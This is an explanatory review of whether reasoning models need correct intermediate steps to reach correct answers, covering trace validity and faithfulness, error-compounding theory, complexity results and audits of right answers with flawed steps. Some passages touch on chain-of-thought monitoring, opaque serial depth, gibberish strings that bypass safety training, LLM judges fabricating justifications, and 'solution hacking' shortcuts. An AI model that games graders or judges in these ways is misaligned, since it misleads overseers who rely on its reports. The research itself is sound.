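# Correct Intermediate Steps and Final-Answer Accuracy in Reasoning Models

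## Reasoning traces, final answers and what counts as a correct step

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before answering. Researchers call the text before the answer a reasoning trace, a chain of thought or, more neutrally, intermediate tokens. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, started the current line of reasoning models, and o3 followed in April 2025. Both solved far more problems in mathematics, science and programming than earlier models that answered directly.

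Correct written reasoning may explain all, some or none of the gain in accuracy. If a model needs correct steps to reach a correct answer, then checking its answers also checks its reasoning. If it doesn't, it can score well on a test with faulty reasoning.

### What o1 and o3 did before they answered

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each new token depends on the tokens before it, so a reasoning trace becomes part of the input from which the model produces its answer. Earlier models could also write out steps when a user asked for them, but OpenAI trained o1 by applying large-scale reinforcement learning to the chain of thought, according to *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes highly rated attempts more likely. OpenAI reported that o1 learned through this training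 to recognise and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when the current one was failing.

o1's results improved with more training and with more computation per question. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. These figures measure answer accuracy, the share of problems where the final answer matches the reference answer, regardless of whether the steps leading to it are correct.

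For o3, OpenAI (2025) increased computation by about another factor of ten, both in training and in answering, and taught the model to use tools while reasoning. The system card for o3 and o4-mini, a safety document published with the models, gives cropping an image, searching the web and running Python code as examples. Neither account explains what the scoring rule rewarded. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or on passing tests, while a process reward scores the individual steps. Outside accounts of o1 disagree about which was used. *A Systematic Assessment of OpenAI o1-Preview for Higher Order Thinking in Education* (2024) suggests that the steps may have been rewarded, whereas *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reward for the final answer only.

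Users never saw the raw traces of either model. OpenAI's main stated reason was monitoring. It hoped to check the raw traces for signs of trouble, such as a model manipulating its user, and thought this would work only if it had not trained the traces to look acceptable. It did not want to show users traces that lacked such training. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. The arrangement had critics from the first day, including Willison (2024), who objected in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that, as a software developer, he was paying for tokens he could not inspect. Outside researchers could not read o1's hidden tokens either, only count them, as *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) explains.

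Users got a summary written by a model instead of the raw trace. OpenAI has kept this practice for later models. Its developer guide, *Reasoning models*, says that a hidden trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens and that developers can request a summary. In the guide's example, the question is the capital of France. The summary mentions a plan to add a hint of the city's charm, but the answer is a single plain sentence naming Paris.

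One question to o1 or o3 could produce a raw trace, a summary, and a visible solution, which is the worked solution addressed to the user. OpenAI trained o1 to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer, so the texts overlap, but a clean solution could still follow a muddled trace. Outsiders who graded "o1's reasoning" were grading the visible solution or the summary. Much of the research therefore uses models with open traces, such as R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

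OpenAI has retired both o1 and o3. ChatGPT no longer offers o3, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page said developer access would end on 23 October 2026 for o1 and 11 December 2026 for o3. Their current successors are GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI presented in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### One problem, four solutions

A baker fills 6 boxes with 4 rolls each and then sells 9 rolls. How many rolls are left? The correct answer is 15, and a model might reach it, or miss it, in any of these ways:

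| Version | Written steps | Stated answer | Steps valid? | Answer correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 × 4 = 24; 24 − 9 = 15 | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 6 × 4 = 24; 24 − 9 = 15 | 51 | Yes | No |
| C | 6 × 4 = 26; 26 − 9 = 17 | 17 | No | No |
| D | 6 × 4 = 26; 26 − 9 = 15 | 15 | No | Yes |

A trace is valid when every step is true of the problem and follows from what came before, so that the trace derives the answer. In version B, the steps derive 15, but the model then miscopies it. Version C has one false product. The subtraction after it is correct (26 − 9 = 17), but the answer is wrong because the subtraction uses that product. In version D, a second error happens to cancel the first. A grader who checks only answers will pass A and D, while one who checks only steps will pass A and B. If a model produced each version once, its answer accuracy would be 50%, and half of its correct answers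 would come from invalid traces.

Validity can be judged from the text alone. Usefulness is about what the text does for the model. A trace is useful if its presence raises the chance of a correct answer, or in symbols:

P(correct answer | problem and trace) > P(correct answer | problem alone)

Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of the field, call this property utility and keep it apart from validity. One measure they describe compares how strongly a model predicts the right answer *a* to a question *q* with the trace *t* and without it:

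log g(a | q, t) − log g′(a | q)

Here g is a model trained to predict the answer from the question and the trace, and g′ is trained to predict it from the question only. If the probability of "15" is 0.5 without the trace and 0.9 with it, the trace adds log₂(0.9/0.5), about 0.85 bits. The formula does not measure whether the steps are true. Version D would count as useful if writing it made 15 more likely, and version A would count as useless if the model was going to answer 15 anyway.

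A trace is faithful when it accurately describes the computation that produced the answer. Version A looks faithful, but a model that had seen the problem many times in training could retrieve 15 directly and write the multiplication only because solutions normally contain one. The trace would then be valid but unfaithful. Version D may also be unfaithful, since 26 − 9 is not 15 and the model probably didn't get 15 by subtracting from 26. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that researchers more often use "faithful" to mean consistent with the question and the earlier steps, which is close to validity. From here on, it refers only to the match between the trace and the computation.

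### Why "correct step" is hard to define

The rolls problem has two steps and no false starts, but real traces are much less tidy. Before grading a step, researchers have to decide where it begins and ends. Many studies split traces at sentences or line breaks, which produces units of very different sizes depending on how a model formats its text. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) splits them more finely. For example, it divides "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" into a result and a plan, because only the result can be true or false. The study divided 1,260 traces from five models this way and recorded which units drew on which others. The open reasoning model QwQ-32B averaged about 456 units per trace on AIME problems.

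Much of a long trace is exploration that the model later abandons. Lee and colleagues used an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's steps or answers) to mark errors in mathematics and science traces. In the reasoning models, 79.6% of the wrong steps had no link to the final answer, 14.4% fed into a wrong answer, and 6.0% fed into a right one. These figures are estimates, since language models also identified most of the links and the researchers checked only samples by hand. Even so, a rule that rejects a trace for any false sentence would mostly penalize errors that the answer does not depend on.

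Some false statements are also deliberate. A proof by contradiction assumes something false and shows that it leads to an absurdity. A search through cases assumes one possibility after another, and most of them turn out to be false. The same traces contained 161 proof-by-contradiction patterns and 2,514 case-search patterns. Grading such an assumption by its truth would be a mistake, but a grader can check whether the model reasoned properly from it and dropped it at the right time.

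Errors that the model repairs are harder to classify. In one trace, a model adding up the mass of a chemical group wrote 16 + 13 = 31, then replaced it with 16 + 29 = 45. Models made about 19 checks per trace in the middle of their reasoning, compared with 6 checks of a completed answer. When models explicitly corrected themselves, they sometimes replaced statements that were already right, but the share of right statements rose from 64% to 84%.

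Whether the first sum counts as a wrong step depends on the method used to judge it. The labelling rule in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) marks a step incorrect if later reasoning had to fix a flaw in it, even when the final answer is right. Lee and Hockenmaier describe a different approach, which values a step by the probability of reaching the correct answer from that point. It needs only the reference answer, with no human grading of steps. Because this approach measures a step's usefulness rather than its validity, a slip that the model nearly always catches would score well, even though the labelling rule would mark it incorrect.

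A solution can also omit a justification. For example, a solution to the rolls problem might read "6 × 4 = 24, so 15 are left," where every statement is true but the subtraction is missing. Lee and Hockenmaier treat this as a failure of coherence, because a step's preconditions do not appear earlier. They keep it separate from validity because the conclusion can still be deduced. How much a solution may leave out depends on the reader. They cite two annotation projects on the same set of science explanations that disagreed on whether the statement "A part of something is present in that something" was necessary.

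The standard for a correct step also depends on which text is graded. A false start that is later repaired is normal in a raw trace, but an uncorrected false line is an error in a visible solution that a student or an engineer will rely on, and a gap may be one too. Error rates from two studies are comparable only if both studies divided the text in the same way, treated repairs in the same way, and made the same choice between trace and solution, which is often not the case.

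### Two positions

Many researchers hold that mathematics, code and other long tasks need correct steps, and that a correct final answer is too weak a test. The modest form of this view is hard to dispute. As Lee and Hockenmaier write, a correct answer does not imply a correct trace, so answer accuracy alone cannot measure reasoning ability. They add that trace quality matters for improving models, because some training and search methods score partial solutions.

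The stronger form says that wrong steps cause wrong answers. Later lines of a calculation use the results of earlier ones, as in version C. A program runs its faulty lines along with its correct ones. A proof consists of its steps, and there may be no final number to check. An uncorrected error can spread to more places in a longer task, which makes it less safe to count on a lucky cancellation like the one in version D. Early systems relied on the link between wrong steps and wrong answers. Lee and colleagues mention methods that generated several solutions and discarded any that contained an error. The figures on abandoned branches do not refute the stronger form if it covers only the steps on which the answer depends, not every sentence in the trace.

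In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2026), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State University accept that models do better when they generate tokens before an answer. But they deny that those tokens must mean what they appear to mean, or that the tokens' correctness explains the gain.

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the way a model like R1 is trained does not guarantee a correct trace. An external checker verifies the final answer, and training then makes the whole sequence that led to it more likely, whatever its middle contained. The models learned from human writing, so it is not surprising that their traces sound human, full of "hmm" and "wait". DeepSeek presented an "aha" in one of R1's traces as a moment of insight. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the only thing that changed after the "aha" was that the model had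 one more token in its context.

In their own maze experiments, valid traces and correct solutions were only loosely correlated. DeepSeek's first version, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese in its traces, and they report that accuracy fell when the company retrained it to write readable English. In studies with human participants, R1's long traces were the best material for training smaller models, but readers rated them lowest for interpretability.

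What, then, do the tokens do? The group offers a suggestion that it labels speculative. A trace may work as a prompt augmentation, extra text PA that makes a model more likely to solve a task T:

P(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T))

Sol(y, T) means that the output y solves the task. The inequality is the same as the one for a useful trace, and it doesn't require that a person be able to read PA, let alone agree with it. As a precedent, the paper cites strings of apparent gibberish that get models to ignore their safety training.

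The paper's practical concern is misplaced trust. In another of the group's studies, people who could not check a solution themselves accepted more wrong answers when they saw a trace or a summary with the answer than when they saw the answer alone. The group therefore wants users to verify the solution, with specialised software if necessary, and to stop treating a plausible trace as evidence that it is correct.

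They make a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. They accept that a trace can have interpretable meaning, and argue only that it need not and that users cannot rely on it. They exclude after-the-fact summaries, research into how tokens help the model, and tool calls, which have to make sense to an outside program. o3 searched the web and ran code while reasoning, so the argument doesn't cover part of what it generated before answering.

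Some of the ReasoningFlow results fit poorly with this position. In reasoning models, 78.1% of steps later endorsed in the trace were correct, compared with 66.2% of steps followed by uncertainty and 45.6% of steps followed by a negative remark. Phrases of doubt are therefore informative about whether the preceding step is correct. Kambhampati and colleagues could answer that the correlation may be spurious. The figures do not show that the doubt causes anything, but they make it difficult to dismiss such phrases as decoration.

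Both camps can agree that a user who needs a proof needs a valid visible solution, and that someone has to check it. They disagree about whether the answer is correct because the raw trace is correct, and whether developers should spend effort on improving the trace.

### Four questions that experiments can answer

"Do the steps have to be correct?" is too broad to test, but it contains four narrower questions that researchers can test separately:

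- **How often do right answers have wrong steps?** This means counting cases like version D. Graders take problems that a model answered correctly and go through the steps. The count alone does not reveal whether the wrong steps made any difference to the answer.
- **Does training on right steps help?** Researchers can train one copy of a model to imitate correct traces and another to imitate corrupted ones, a method known as supervised fine-tuning, and compare their answer accuracy. They can also compare process rewards with outcome rewards.
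- **Does a wrong step harm the answer?** Here the experimenter alters a trace partway through and lets the model continue. A step that measurably changes the probability of the final answer is a consequential step. It may be consequential without being valid, and the model may also repair the damage.
- **Do the steps describe the computation?** This is the question of faithfulness, and reading the trace cannot settle it. A test needs some independent handle on what produced the answer, for example a hint that the experimenter plants in the question and that the trace may or may not mention.

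## Theoretical reasons why a wrong step should or should not spoil the answer

The claim that wrong steps cause wrong answers has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that a problem takes n steps, that a model gets each step right with probability p, and that a slip at one step makes slips at the others neither more nor less likely. If the answer is correct only when every step is correct, then

P(correct answer) = p^n

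A model that gets 98% of its steps right will solve 67% of 20-step problems but only 2% of 200-step problems. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves the formula behind these figures, pⁿ, where p is the accuracy per step and n is the number of steps. It also gives an upper bound, e^(−εn), where ε = 1 − p is the error rate per step. When ε is 2%, every additional 50 steps cut accuracy to a little over a third of what it was.

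*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces the best-known version of the argument to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who applied it to single tokens in 2023. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token output is entirely correct only 37% of the time (0.99^100). LeCun concluded that models that write one token at a time were "doomed" on long outputs.

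The formula is circular as evidence about whether steps need to be correct, because its proof assumes that the answer is right if and only if all the steps are. The proof shows how demanding long tasks become under that assumption. Real traces do not fit the formula. With 98% accuracy per unit, it predicts a final-answer accuracy of 0.01% for a trace of 456 units, the average for QwQ-32B on AIME problems, yet o1 solved most of the problems on the 2024 AIME.

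### Which assumptions fail

The formula leaves out correction. Suppose the model catches and fixes a share c of its slips. Then a step stays wrong with probability (1 − p)(1 − c), and

P(correct answer) = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)]^n

If the model corrects 90% of its errors, the rate of uncorrected errors per step falls from 2% to 0.2%, and accuracy on 200 steps is back at 67%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the model take about ten times as many steps with the same accuracy.

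Repairing 90% of slips is harder than it sounds. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) splits the job into detecting that a solution is wrong, locating the first wrong step and producing a corrected solution. A model that succeeded 97% of the time at each of these would repair 91% of its slips. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains models to do this inside the trace, where a step that flags an error leads to a new step that replaces the faulty one. A model can also "correct" steps that were right, and even a small rate of such false alarms is costly, because there are so many right steps to spoil:

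| Steps | No repair | 90% of slips repaired | 90% repaired, but 1% of right steps spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 96% | 79% |
| 200 | 2% | 67% | 9% |
| 2,000 | about 0% | 2% | about 0% |

There is some sign of both effects in practice. In *Through the Valley* (2025), small models gave much longer responses and lost accuracy on simple arithmetic after training on 8,000 long traces. Accuracy gradually recovered with training on more long traces, which the paper links to more effective checking.

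Independence fails too. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that an error at one step raises the chance of an error at the next. That sounds like bad news for long traces, but for a given average error rate it is good news, because the errors pile up in fewer traces and leave more of them clean. If two steps are each right 90% of the time, both are right in 81% of traces when slips are independent and in 90% when the slips always coincide. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) uses a form of the product that does not need independence:

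P(all steps correct) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here pₖ is the probability that step k is correct given that all the earlier steps were, so it does not depend on what happens after the first error. It may still fall as a trace gets longer. *The Deterministic Horizon* models the error rate as rising with depth, on the idea that a model's attention to its own earlier output fades. However, it inferred the rise from overall accuracy and did not measure how often models err after a run of correct steps.

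Nor is every step necessary, as the abandoned branches in long traces show. Arbuzov and colleagues make a related point about tokens. They divide an output of n tokens into k key tokens, which depend on distant context, and the rest, which follow from grammar and nearby words:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Key tokens have error rate e_key, and all other tokens have error rate e_non. If a 2,000-token trace contains 20 key tokens with a 2% error rate, and the other tokens are almost never wrong, accuracy is again 67%. If the number of key tokens, k, stops growing at some point, making the trace longer barely lowers accuracy.

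This is a plausible correction, but Arbuzov and colleagues did not fit the formula to data. They base the size of k on a measurement in which about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended on distant context. Ordinary text is a poor guide to calculations, where a digit copied from the previous line depends only on nearby text, but copying it wrongly can make everything after it wrong.

### Right answers from invalid traces

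A more general formula makes no assumption about which steps matter. Every trace is either valid or invalid, so

P(right answer) = P(valid) × P(right | valid) + P(invalid) × P(right | invalid)

The compounding formula is the special case in which P(valid) is p^n, a valid trace always gives the right answer, and an invalid trace never does. It is reasonable to put P(right | valid) close to 1, since a model with a valid trace can fail only by misreporting the result, as in version B of the rolls problem. The main disagreement is about P(right | invalid), the probability that a model gives the right answer after an invalid trace.

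Suppose 25% of invalid traces still reach the right answer. With 20 steps, each 98% likely to be correct, accuracy is 75%, compared with 67% if every error spoiled the answer, and 11% of the right answers come from invalid traces. With 200 steps, accuracy is 26% instead of 2%, and 93% of the right answers come from invalid traces. On long tasks, then, accuracy depends almost entirely on how often a trace reaches the right answer after an error. Counting repaired traces as valid rather than invalid changes the share of right answers attributed to each group, but not the total accuracy.

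The number of possible answers sets a floor for the last factor. A model whose reasoning has failed completely can still guess, and a blind guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, a quarter of the time on a four-option question, and one time in a thousand on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

Errors can also cancel, as they did in version D, and this happens most easily when there are few states to be in. Imagine a model that follows a lamp through n flips of a switch, writing "on" or "off" after each. If it writes the wrong state with probability ε at each step and then continues from what it wrote, any even number of slips leaves the last entry right:

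P(right answer) = [1 + (1 − 2ε)^n] / 2

At ε = 2% and 200 flips, only 2% of the traces are valid but 50% of the answers are right, which is no better than a coin toss. A high last factor therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is doing well.

Some operations discard an error that reaches them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LogiNumSynth*, generated puzzles that mix logical rules with arithmetic, together with a correct derivation of each answer. In one puzzle, the model had to compute 4 × 6,475 − 67 + 80 = 25,913 and wrote 26,047 instead. The last step then took the smaller of two numbers:

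min(88 × 25,913 − 96, −69) = −69

The result is the same with 26,047, as it would be with any positive whole number. The model got full marks for its answer and 0.6 out of 1 for its process. Taking a maximum, rounding, comparing a value with a threshold and multiplying by zero can all hide an error like this.

In another of these puzzles, a model swapped Clementia and Joscelin when stating how they were related. It then applied a rule that needed the correct relationship and got the right answer, so the mistake may have been only in what it wrote.

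The scores in *LogiNumSynth* also allow a rough estimate of the last factor. On a set with hard logic and hard arithmetic, DeepSeek-R1 answered 92.6% of the puzzles correctly, with an average process score of 76.35%. A fully correct derivation that reaches the right answer scores 1, so at most 76.35% of the responses can have contained one. Among the rest, the share of right answers was at least

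(0.926 − 0.7635) / (1 − 0.7635) ≈ 69%

This is a high figure for puzzles with numerical answers, but it does not show that 69% of serious errors were harmless. Liu and colleagues scored a summary that the model wrote after its analysis, and a step in that summary could lose credit if the model left out one of the facts it used. Many of the faults may therefore be omissions from the summary rather than mistakes in reasoning.

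A model may also have the answer before it starts reasoning, because the problem was in its training data or because the question reveals the answer. An invalid trace then does not affect the answer, and the last factor can approach 1.

None of these exceptions, such as a lucky guess or a second error that cancels the first, applies when the output is itself the derivation. A proof is right exactly when it is valid, so P(right | invalid) is zero by definition and the identity reduces to P(right) = P(valid). This condition applies to the proof the model submits, not to its raw trace.

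### Why some problems need intermediate tokens

The formulas above represent steps only as possible sources of error. Other theoretical work explains why a model would need to write anything before it answers, and the reason affects which errors should matter.

Most large language models are transformers, which produce each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does many operations in parallel, but only later layers can use its results, so the number of layers limits how many operations can build on one another in one pass. Writing a token gets around this limit because the next pass can use that token from the first layer onward.

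Composing permutations is a good example. A permutation of five items is a reordering, such as (2, 1, 3, 4, 5), which swaps the first two. To compose σ with π, read off the entries of σ in the order that π lists: if π begins with 2, the result begins with the second entry of σ. Take three permutations:

a = (2, 1, 3, 4, 5), b = (2, 3, 4, 5, 1), c = (1, 2, 3, 5, 4)

1. Composing a with b gives (1, 3, 4, 5, 2).
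2. Composing that result with c gives (1, 3, 4, 2, 5).

Once the model has written down the first result, the second step is a simple lookup. A list of 200 permutations takes 199 lookups. A model that writes nothing could compose neighbouring pairs in parallel, then pairs of the results, and so on, which takes eight rounds for 200 permutations. But the number of rounds grows with the length of the list, and the model has a fixed number of layers.

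In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on this task. Without intermediate tokens, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5 at random. Models that wrote out the partial results could solve the task. Because those results also gave the models more information during training, the researchers trained other models to predict the same results without feeding them back in. These models did not solve the task well, which suggests that the gain came from feeding the results back in.

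In this task, a wrong step makes the final answer wrong unless a later error happens to cancel it. If the model writes (3, 1, 4, 5, 2) at step 1, for example, a correct step 2 gives (3, 1, 4, 2, 5), which is wrong. Permutations are reversible, so correct steps applied to different partial results always give different final ones. Taking a minimum is not reversible, which is why it could still give the right result in the *LogiNumSynth* puzzle despite the miscalculation.

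Under realistic assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers without writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰. Circuits of a fixed depth can solve these problems however long the input. Composing permutations of five items is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹, where circuit depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. The results assume the standard conjecture that the two classes differ. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) connects composing permutations, a form of state tracking, to practical tasks such as analysing chess moves and executing code.

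*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves, on the same assumption, that a transformer of fixed depth cannot directly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, or solve systems of linear equations of every size, unless its size grows faster than any polynomial. The paper also constructs transformers of constant size, with four or five layers, that solve both tasks by writing out the working. In its experiments, three-layer models that wrote out steps were almost perfect, while models that answered directly mostly scored below 60%.

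The number of intermediate tokens also matters. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) finds that they add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If the number grows in proportion to the input, a slightly generalised transformer can follow any process with a finite set of states, which includes composing permutations of five items. If it grows polynomially, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Li and colleagues similarly prove by construction that a transformer of fixed depth can use T tokens to compute anything a circuit of T logic gates can. Each token records the output of one gate, and the model looks up the inputs to the next gate in earlier tokens.

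These theorems describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they do not show whether a particular model needs tokens for a particular problem. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives upper bounds on the opaque serial depth of real models. This is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations (additions, multiplications and the like) that a model can carry out without passing through something a person could interpret, such as a written token. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds run from 4,490 operations for the smallest version measured to 11,662 for the largest. These operations are not steps of reasoning, but the rolls problem could still easily fit into a single pass. A wrong written step might then do no harm, because the model never needed it.

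The bound depends on the model's design. Some experimental models feed back their internal activations instead of tokens, which multiplies their depth by the number of rounds. A thousand rounds in a model as deep as the smallest Gemma 3 would allow about 4.5 million operations in a row with nothing written down. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that no open-source model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on its version of the measure. It also cites a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Current models therefore still seem to depend on written tokens for long serial work.

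### What the tokens have to carry

The theorems do not imply that any text is enough. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that meaningless filler tokens, such as rows of dots, let transformers solve some problems they otherwise could not. Filler gives the model more room for parallel work, but it carries no results from one pass to the next, and a transformer with a polynomial number of filler tokens still cannot solve problems outside TC⁰. When a serial problem is too deep for one pass, the tokens have to carry information about the computation's progress.

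They do not have to carry it in a form that is true when a person reads it. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare the model to someone who works at a whiteboard, loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word each time. What this person writes only has to make sense to the same person ten seconds later. As an example, they take the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term is computed from all the earlier ones:

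1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42

A program could add 10 to every value before writing it down, and subtract 10 whenever it reads one:

11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52

Every value in the second list is wrong as a Catalan number, but the program subtracts 10 from the last one and reports 42, which is right. The trace is useful even though it is not valid as written. If the program wrote 25 instead of 24, however, it would read the value back as 15 instead of 14, and the answer would be wrong. The intermediate values still have to be correct in the program's own encoding. The program could also compute two terms at a time and write down only the second, which would leave gaps in the trace without affecting the answer.

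Feng and colleagues used readable mathematics in their construction, and they take this as a sign that language models can express meaningful thoughts. But they chose the readable format, and their proof shows only that such a transformer exists. None of these theorems establishes which format a model will learn in training, whatever the reward. Sheffield and colleagues designed their measure of depth to account for this. It depends on the model's design and not on the legibility of its output, so a model's depth does not increase when its trace becomes garbled during ordinary training.

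Training gives one reason to expect readable steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a language model first learns to predict human writing, which is easier if it uses words and numbers with their usual meanings. There is no obvious reason for a model that already uses "24" to mean 24 to start writing 34 instead. Reasoning training, however, rewards whatever trace leads to a solution. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it has so far shaped traces less than the original training did, but that this could change if developers scale it up significantly. If they are right, a false number in a current model's trace will usually reflect an error in the model's computation. On a serial problem, that error should then spoil the answer unless the model corrects it or a later operation removes its effect.

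## Audits of right answers for wrong steps in mathematics and science

Audits of solved problems measure how often a model reaches the right answer after an error, a factor that the theory does not specify. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) calls a right answer with a faulty solution a "false positive". In published audits, false positives make up from under 1% to 100% of a model's right answers.

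### Physics solutions by recent models

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, audited solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The problems came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of 2,500 very hard questions. They kept physics questions that had an exact answer and needed several steps of reasoning, and dropped any that turned out to be ill-posed, which left 79. Each model solved each question once in numbered steps, which gave 237 visible solutions.

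They defined the first error as the earliest step that makes a false claim about the problem, about physics or mathematics, or about the solution's own earlier steps. Such a step counts even if the model later corrects it or never uses it. Trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, and neither is leaving out the justification for a plausible claim.

Physicists checked 174 of the solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 debated all 237, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The result was:

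| | No error in the steps | Error in the steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 130 | 24 | 154 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 83 | 83 |
| Total | 130 | 107 | 237 |

Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) contained an error. These 24 made up 22% of the 107 solutions with an error. All 130 solutions without an error had right answers, but this is partly true by definition, since a wrong final answer is itself a false claim.

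Most of the 24 errors had little effect on the solutions. In eight cases, the model corrected the error or abandoned the line of reasoning that contained it. For example, one model stated that a quantum channel had a Choi rank (a measure of its complexity) of one, then calculated the correct value several steps later. Another seven errors were in side remarks, such as a wrong description of a wave's phase when the question asked only for its amplitude.

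Seven more were mistakes in algebra or arithmetic that did not change the requested result. In one derivation, the same wrong factor of 1 or −1 appeared twice, so the two copies multiplied to 1. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives a simpler example, in which a model finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks for |x|.

Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. One question asked, in part, whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute is attached to the bridge. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude decreases, which is a different quantity. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass. The other question asked how many eigenvalues in a theory with extra dimensions lie below 14. The model wrongly concluded that each non-zero eigenvalue occurs twice. There are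 actually two separate ones, at about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

The rate therefore depends on which errors count. Only 1.3% of the right answers (2 of 154) had no valid argument behind them. Excluding repaired errors and side remarks, 92 solutions in this sample had an error that affected the derivation of the answer, and 9 of these (about 10%) still reached the right answer.

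These counts are small and somewhat uncertain. The physicists and the language models agreed on only 79% of the solutions both checked for errors, and the lead author decided 16 of the 24 labels. The labellers also had the reference answers, which may have made them more likely to miss subtle errors in solutions with correct final answers.

### Language models as step checkers

Experts are expensive, so most large audits use an LLM judge. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight models as judges on the same solutions. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions that the judge flags and the share of clean solutions that it passes. Guessing scores 50%. The judges averaged 64% without the reference answer and 80% with it.

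Most of this improvement came from comparing final answers. With the reference answer, judges flagged 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong final answers. On the 24 solutions with a right answer and a flawed step, detection fell by 8 points, a difference small enough to be chance, even though the prompt had warned judges that a right answer can follow a false step. A program that compared only final answers would have scored 89%, better than the average judge, because it would catch all 83 wrong answers and pass all 130 clean solutions, though it would miss all 24 solutions with a flawed step and a right answer.

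The researchers then gave seven of the judges a false reference answer and left the solutions unchanged. When the false reference matched a flawed solution's wrong conclusion, the share of flawed solutions the judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true reference. Judges that had located the exact faulty step without a reference now passed the solution in 55% of cases. When the false reference contradicted a correct solution, the share of correct solutions the judges flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of these new flags, the judges blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning where the labellers had found no error.

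False references also misled stronger judges. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the best judge when given no reference, flagging 73% of flawed solutions and passing 96% of clean ones. But on solutions with wrong answers, its flag rate fell from 83% to 19% when it was given a false reference that matched the wrong answer.

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes two ways a judge can pass bad reasoning. In one case, the judge solved the problem itself, confirmed the answer and did not detect that the steps were scrambled. In the other, the judge detected that the steps were reversed, but made up a justification and gave full marks.

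A program can find some errors without a judge. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) generated engineering problems from 150 templates and used a program to recompute the arithmetic shown in models' solutions. The share of right answers with at least one wrong calculation ranged from 0.6% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 23.2% for Qwen3-235B-2507. Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same answer accuracy as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, about 99%, but the program flagged 14.3% of Claude's right answers.

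An expert agreed with about 90% of the program's flags, so few were false alarms. But even combined with an LLM judge, the program found only 36% of the flawed steps that experts had marked in solutions with right answers. When Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules in solutions with right answers, four LLM judges labelled at most about a third of them as errors. An automatic audit may therefore report a low error rate because the checker missed many of the errors.

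### Right answers by shortcut

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for a different fault, which they call solution hacking. A solution is a hack if its answer is right but, at an essential step, the model searched, guessed or recalled something where the problem was meant to test a derivation. They ask three things:

- Does the shortcut replace the step that the problem is meant to test?
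- Does it bypass the ability in question, as opposed to being another legitimate way to use it?
- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or does it show only that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

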